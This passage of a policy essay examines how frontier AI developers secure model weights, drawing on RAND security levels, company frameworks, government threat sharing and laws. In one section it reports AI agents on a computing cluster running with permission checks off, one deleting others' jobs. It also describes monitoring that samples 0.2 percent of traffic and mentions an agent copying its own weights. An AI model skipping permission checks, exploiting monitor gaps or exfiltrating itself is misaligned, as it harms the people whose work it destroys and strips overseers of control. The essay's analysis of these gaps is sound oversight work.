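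Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one critic on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that going further would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the weights. These changes could slow the development of new models. The unnamed sources reached the same judgment, though they and Rosen may all have relied on the same assessments. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together.

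If the report is right, the two companies can stop many criminals but probably not a standard operation by a leading cyber power, which SL4 is meant to stop.

Anthropic published its second risk report of 2026 on August 14, with an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3, are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic also said it believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

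Anthropic's statement about its own defenses is fairly strong evidence, since companies rarely gain by admitting a weakness. Its statement about its competitors is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their networks and its own gap looks better if they all have it too.

ASL-3 and SL3 treat insiders differently. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, while ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's policy originally required ASL-3 to stop the company's own employees. A revision of May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, excluded those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, although they are the insiders best placed to steal them. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still be somewhat below SL3, which would fit the Financial Times's finding.

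The August report lists ten controls. Anthropic had already announced three of them in 2025: limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and lists of approved programs. The other seven are:

- hardware login keys
- approval of devices
- restrictions on where in the cloud files may be stored
- a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
- separation of the network into parts
- central monitoring that looks for unusual activity
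- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations

RAND's lists put hardware keys at SL2, approval by several people at SL3 and strict lists of approved programs at SL4. So Anthropic seems to have measures from several levels, which "at or just below SL3" summarizes. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but blacked out the caveats and didn't show which six controls they apply to. An outsider therefore can't tell, for example, whether the limits on outgoing data cover every data center.

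Anthropic expects protecting its weights to become harder. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies, and it thinks AI improves attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. Its success against distillation also makes weight theft more attractive to rivals that can no longer get what they want through false accounts.

Individual companies' records may also not show simple lapses. In *Security*, a talk on data center security, the head of the SL5 Task Force said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She didn't name any company, and she expected the practice to decline. RAND rules out storage on local devices from SL2 upward.

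### What the developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. They did not specify which class of attacker they would defend against or what level of security they would reach. Most have since published their own policies, which differ widely.

Anthropic's early policies required the company to have a fixed standard of protection in place once a model could do certain dangerous things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, reorganized this around two kinds of public document: risk reports, due every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for the coming months and years. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* quotes Anthropic as calling these goals "no hard commitments", though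 the company also wrote that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. On April 2 the company announced that it had achieved this, because the projects had started, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Starting the projects is evidence that Anthropic is trying, but they won't make the weights any safer until they produce something that works.

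The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, lists kinds of controls, such as access management and independent audits, but doesn't name the attackers they must stop. Nevo criticized it for not committing to any concrete measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework does use RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can do all of that research. Nevo objected to the choice of SL2, which isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders. He takes such policies as proof that the companies don't plan to protect their systems robustly. But a written minimum can be lower than what a company does in practice, and Google has defended itself against state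 hackers since at least 2010, when it disclosed an attack from China.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which leaves much to Meta's judgment. xAI said in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information, a level of protection that would be close to SL3.

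| Developer | Target for protecting weights | Claimed or reported state | Date | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies (ASL-3); further goals not binding | Not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers | August 2026 | Anthropic itself |
| Anthropic | See above | At or just below SL3 | December 2026 | Unknown assessors, according to the Financial Times |
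| OpenAI | No class of attacker named in the framework | At or just below SL3 | Framework 2025, report December 2026 | Unknown assessors, according to the Financial Times |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | No level claimed in the framework | 2025 | No known outside check against the target |
| Meta | Prevent theft where practicable | No level claimed in the framework | 2025 | No known outside check against the target |
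| xAI | Stop motivated non-state attackers | Target met | August 2025 | xAI itself |
| Zhipu | Invest in protecting unreleased weights | No level claimed in the pledge | May 2024 | No known outside check against the target |

Several of these documents are more than a year old, so they are poor evidence of how the companies protect their newest models. xAI's report that it has met its target also doesn't show that it is ahead of Anthropic, because xAI made only a general claim, while Anthropic published its controls and said which attackers it can't stop.

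### Which attackers matter for which model?

RAND doesn't specify which level a model needs. The right level depends on who would gain from stealing the model. Anthropic originally left the most capable states out of the attackers ASL-3 was meant to stop, because it expected the models of that time to add little to what those states could already do. This is reasonable for a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a chemical weapon. Theft by a small terrorist group is then a greater concern than theft by a large state, because the group may not have the chemists that the state already has.

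The same argument fails for a model that can do AI research. A terrorist group couldn't do much with it, but a state with its own chips and AI industry could use it to catch up or get ahead. Such a model needs protection mainly from the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover. Google DeepMind accordingly recommends more security for research automation than for weapons in its framework. Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose SL5.

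Anthropic's policy is least firm on this point. GovAI explains that at the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which aren't binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, separates its recommendations for the whole industry from what the company plans to do itself. This is partly reasonable, because no company can reach SL5 alone and a promise to do so would be empty. But it also means that nobody has made a binding promise to have the protection ready before the model is ready.

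### How much is each kind of check worth?

Most of what outsiders know comes from the developers themselves. A company assessing itself may want to look good, and it can report only the failures it knows about. The August report describes a failure that went unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the traffic of contractors who rated Claude's answers. ai.rud.is puts this at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nothing alerted the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this more serious than anything else in the report, including the higher risk rating that other outlets led with.

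A limit on outgoing data can fail in the same way as the filters did, although the filters had nothing to do with weights. If asked in March 2026 whether its filters were on, Anthropic would probably have answered honestly but incorrectly.

The report also describes an incident in April 2026, when contractors at outside companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key gave access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. No weights left the company. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but most of the two weeks had passed by then.

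Monitoring has gaps too. Anthropic checks some of its internal AI traffic for signs that a model is misbehaving, and it samples one large category of tool use at a rate of 0.2 percent. If a misbehaving agent makes 100 requests and each has a separate 0.2 percent chance of being in the sample, the chance that the monitor sees at least one is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

In one case, agents on a sensitive computing cluster ran with their permission checks turned off and without any monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many of other people's computing jobs. It would not have noticed an agent quietly copying files this way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

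An outside reviewer is independent and can catch things that a company's own staff easily miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report and saw passages that the public version leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence but finds a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. However, METR reviewed the section on automated research, not the one on weight security. Even someone reviewing the security section would mostly be reading Anthropic's own description of its network, which could reveal that a rule is missing but not that a machine is set up in violation of one.

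Anthropic says that since April 29, a trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and reviewers have needed the trust's approval. That makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a reviewer biased in its favor.

In an attack test, hired specialists try to break in. One successful theft proves that the defense has a hole, regardless of what is in the documentation. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Reading documentation would probably not have revealed them. Because this test targeted monitoring, it is only indirect evidence about how well the weights are protected.

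A test that fails to steal anything is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Suppose that an attacker of a certain strength would succeed half the time. The chance that four separate tests all fail is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent

so a year of quarterly tests without a theft makes a defense that bad unlikely. If the attacker would succeed one time in five, the chance is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, and a clean record over the same year is quite compatible with it. A state that can try repeatedly would still have good odds.

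The result also applies only to attackers like the testers. For SL3, RAND asks for a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code and permission to act as an insider. For SL4, it adds repeated attempts to get the weights out. A commercial team can do much of this, but it can't legally bribe a supplier's technician or tap a telephone network. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen insider credentials. Those tests would come closest to what a foreign intelligence service would do. Their results would still apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test, and Anthropic has said it keeps adding computers at new providers.

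## Do briefings work, and should governments require more?

A briefing improves a developer's security only if it tells the company something new, arrives in time and is something the company can act on. In the invented example of the technician's account, the warning was new, but it came after the company had deleted its earliest logs, and it left out the supplier's name. If each condition held for 60 percent of briefings, independently of the others, about 22 percent (0.6³) would meet all three.

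The third condition depends on the defenses a company already has, so a briefing can't make up for weak protection. A developer at SL3 that hears about a plan by a leading cyber power can block an address or reset passwords within hours, but it can't build an isolated network in a week.

### The record of threat sharing

Apparently nobody has published a measurement of how briefings affect AI developers. The closest evidence comes from 17 interviews that Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) held for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study. The study reports complaints that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies don't know which of many agencies to call. It cites one industry expert and a 2015 Congressional Research Service paper for these complaints, and few of the interviewees were working at AI companies. The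 complaints are believable, but nobody knows how common they are.

Much more data exists on Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA started in 2016 under the 2015 information-sharing law. Participants' computers exchange indicators directly, without anyone reading a notice. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose inspector general reviews the program every two years. These figures come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The last column also counts defensive measures.

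| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators depends mostly on one or two large contributors. In 2022 a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them because of what The Record calls unspecified security concerns, and the total fell by 92 percent in a year. In March 2024 a private security platform joined and added more than 4 million items to each of the two main collections, or 83 percent of one and 89 percent of the other. Without its items, the 2024 total would have been roughly 2 million. The service costs about $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year per participant.

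A large number of indicators isn't necessarily useful. The DHS Office of Inspector General interviewed eight participants for *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), and they generally said they couldn't rely on the information to be useful. Most indicators came with too little context for anyone to decide what to do, and some were false alarms about harmless addresses. CISA couldn't confirm how many indicators it had shared in 2019 and 2020 because its staff had no direct access to the databases, so its totals for those years are unconfirmed.

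CISA upgraded AIS in March 2022 and added a score for how well other sources support an indicator. Participants interviewed for the 2025 review called AIS useful. However, only 10 of the 135 organizations that the inspectors approached gave feedback, and those that found AIS useless had probably left. Neither review measured how many attacks AIS had stopped.

AIS is a weak guide to what happens when an FBI agent warns one company about one supplier, because the agent can give the context that the automated indicators lacked. But sharing among frontier developers would probably depend on a few contributors, as AIS did. There are perhaps a dozen such developers, and if one stopped reporting attacks, everyone else would lose much of the available information. False alarms could also do harm, since a developer that blocks the wrong address at a large cloud provider may cut off many of its own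 customers.

CISA also protects companies with classified indicators that the companies never see. It gives the indicators to approved security providers, which block matching traffic for their customers. CISA shared 1,347 classified indicators with organizations outside the federal government in 2019 and 13,163 in 2020. Using providers avoids the need to clear engineers at AI companies, many of whom can't get clearances, but it works only for threats that a machine can recognize, so it wouldn't help against a recruited employee.

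Audits of defense contractors suggest that some companies are poorly prepared to act on a threat briefing. The Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own compliance with its security rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some had no second login factor and handled known software flaws poorly. A warning that hackers are stealing passwords is of little use to a contractor in that position. These basic failures are less likely at frontier developers, which have far more money, and Anthropic already uses hardware login keys. But the audits are still a good reason not to rely on a company's own word, and health regulators found similar problems when they started to inspect hospitals and insurers.

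### The White House's case for cooperation

The Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements. In July 2026, Stan relayed a Financial Times report that officials were negotiating standards for the release of advanced models (*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball takes the accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

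CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. But the auditors are to monitor the safety of the models, and the controls are mainly meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These measures might catch an AI agent copying its own weights, but the published milestones don't mention theft of weights by hackers or spies.

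There are good arguments for cooperation. Developers have money and skilled staff, want to protect their own property, and know their systems better than any regulator does. A company may be more open about a weakness with a partner than with an agency that can fine it. The government can also change a voluntary program quickly, whereas DHS went more than ten years without updating its computer security guidance for chemical plants.

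Critics reply that companies can stay silent when it suits them. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum, and no outside official could judge whether it mattered because none had heard of it. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI manager, wrote to the board afterward that the company wasn't doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He called the dismissal political, while the company said it was unrelated to his security concerns.

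The electricity industry's history offers some support for the critics. For years the industry's association ran a program of voluntary reliability and security standards, which some utilities didn't follow. After the 2003 blackout, the largest the grid had suffered, Congress passed a law in 2005 that made standards enforceable. Power companies depend on one another in a way that AI developers don't, since one utility's failure can bring down its neighbors' grid. But in both industries, much of the harm from a failure falls on outsiders.

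Outsiders also can't check much of what the government and the companies agree on. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". A Semafor columnist argues, however, that there isn't much to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He says such tests mainly show the government early what a model can do, and that officials would want to keep anything relevant to offensive hacking private anyway.

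Secrecy is easier to defend for weight security than for model testing, because a published list of weak points would help a thief. But this justifies withholding only the details of those weak points. A government could still publish which companies it had inspected, which class of attacker the inspectors considered, and how many serious problems remained unfixed after six months.

### The case for binding rules

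Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) calls the leading companies' security "swiss cheese", borrowing the phrase from the consultancy Gladstone AI. That judgment is from April 2025, a month before Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, so it may be unfair to some companies now.

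Mitch and colleagues sketch a possible mandatory system. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with authority over developers of high-risk models. Each developer would register its models and submit a security plan. Government inspectors would visit, and government hackers would try to break in. A company that fell short would get a deadline to fix the problems, then fines, and finally an order to suspend operations.

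Mitch and colleagues rate this system high for both security and compliance, and self-regulation with government help low for both. The ratings are judgments drawn from seven other systems of security rules, including those for nuclear plants, health data and payment cards. They had too little data on actual security to tell which of those seven works best, so their comparison is good evidence of which rules companies follow but weaker evidence of which ones prevent theft.

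Strict rules could slow research, as Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official who criticized both companies' security, accepts. Whether that price is worth paying depends on how much it reduces theft. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, estimate that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American one. Suppose that new rules slow American research by 10 percent, which costs 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would wipe out a lead of 7.5 months. The rules protect more of the lead than they cost if they lower the yearly chance of theft by more than

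1.2 / 7.5 = 16 percentage points

for example from 30 percent to 14. If the rules slow research by only 2 percent, about 3 points are enough. This leaves out the harm that a thief could do with the model, which favors rules. It also assumes that a thief has the computers to use everything it steals, which favors them too much. Nobody has published good estimates of either the slowdown or the change in risk, so people who disagree about rules are often just guessing at different numbers.

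Rules can also protect large companies from competition, because a security team and a protected building cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. The usual solution is to apply the rules only above a certain size or level of risk. This solves most of the problem at the frontier, where one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and no small company takes part. It helps less when a company is about to cross the threshold and has to pay for everything at once.

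A regulator would also need standards to enforce. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's security measures with existing government and industry standards and found several with no formal counterpart, including limits on how much data a model may send out. The regulator could instead name the attackers a developer must stop and leave the methods to the company. This avoids writing today's technology into law, but someone then has to judge whether each plan is good enough. Health regulators have struggled with this, at one point having 60 investigators for more than a million organizations. With a dozen developers, the number of inspections would be manageable, but hiring people skilled enough to do them would be hard.

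Supporters of open weights worry that if the law obliges a developer to keep dangerous weights from spreading, a court or regulator could treat publication as a breach. Legislators can prevent this by ending the duty when the developer publishes the weights, as the EU's code of practice does. But then a developer can escape an expensive obligation by releasing the model. The American export rule of January 2025 created the same incentive. A government that considers a model too dangerous to release would need a separate rule against releasing it.

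### More help from the state

Rosen argues that developers need classified threat assessments and specialist expertise from the government. This is compatible with Neuberger's position, since a government could both require better security and help provide it. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that companies and agencies share data and analyze threats together, because much of the important information is classified.

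Rosen and Covino propose more specific measures. The NSA's AI Security Center would offer developers and their data centers voluntary help detecting attacks, as it already does for other companies. The Director of National Intelligence would set up channels to deliver threat information to the developers and data centers at suitable classification levels. Trump's June memorandum permits much of this but doesn't require it.

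Requiring more briefings would bring intelligence agencies close to companies that hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, many of them foreigners. The NSA's job includes spying on foreigners, so a European bank might reasonably ask whether the agency that guards the model's weights can also read the bank's prompts. Developers might also find it hard to refuse other requests from an agency whose warnings they depend on.

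The agency could address this objection by monitoring only the machines and cables that carry weights and staying away from stored conversations, under a published agreement, with an outside auditor checking compliance. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because the servers that hold the weights also process customers' prompts. A developer could decline monitoring and still accept a tear line or a list of malicious network addresses, since neither requires access to its systems.

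Sella Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centers goes furthest. It would provide the classified protections that SL5 requires, which no company can buy. But the government has a mixed record of keeping secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, and other attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Owning the only data centers secure enough for the best models would also give the government great power over which companies could run those models and on what terms.

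Rosen and Covino, like Nevo, want to start with a small pilot to find out what such protection costs and whether it works. A pilot risks little money, and the government could have attack teams test it before anyone moved a frontier model there. A pilot wouldn't settle who should control a full-sized site, so Congress would do well to write rules on access before it pays for one.

### What the law already requires

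Developers already have some legal duties to protect weights. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers in general. The EU's AI Act requires adequate security for the most capable models, and a July 2025 code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
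| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training calculations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Duty on weights | Publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and follow it | Much the same | Adequate security; signatories of the code name the attackers and adopt listed or equivalent measures |
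| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for serious security breaches, under the code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California lets each company set its own security standard in a written framework. The framework must describe how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from changing or transferring its unreleased weights, but the law doesn't specify which attackers the company must be able to stop. The company may redact details for security reasons if it explains in general terms what it removed. Because a company breaks the law if it ignores its framework or makes misleading statements about it, its voluntary promises become binding, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

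California's reporting duty has a large gap because the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft, even if it knew. OpenAI wouldn't have had to report its 2023 intrusion either. New York's legislature first passed a bill covering thefts that clearly raised the risk of serious harm, but later amendments brought the law close to California's wording, apparently including the death-or-injury condition.

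The EU's code is more demanding. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3's aim. The listed measures include an inventory of every place that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks and outside security reviews. Signatories must also report serious breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office. An American developer that signed could therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it has no legal duty to report to the FBI.

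The code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so they end at about the point where stealing the model no longer gives the thief an advantage. They also end when the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still binds it, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

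The penalties differ more than the duties. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, about 0.2 percent of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent training Grok 4. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

New York can't have fined anyone yet, because its law isn't in force. It is unclear whether California or the EU has taken any action over the security of model weights. The EU has had the power to impose fines only since August, and California's attorney general would have to prove that a company broke its own framework or misled people about it. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so California may have to defend its law before relying on it.
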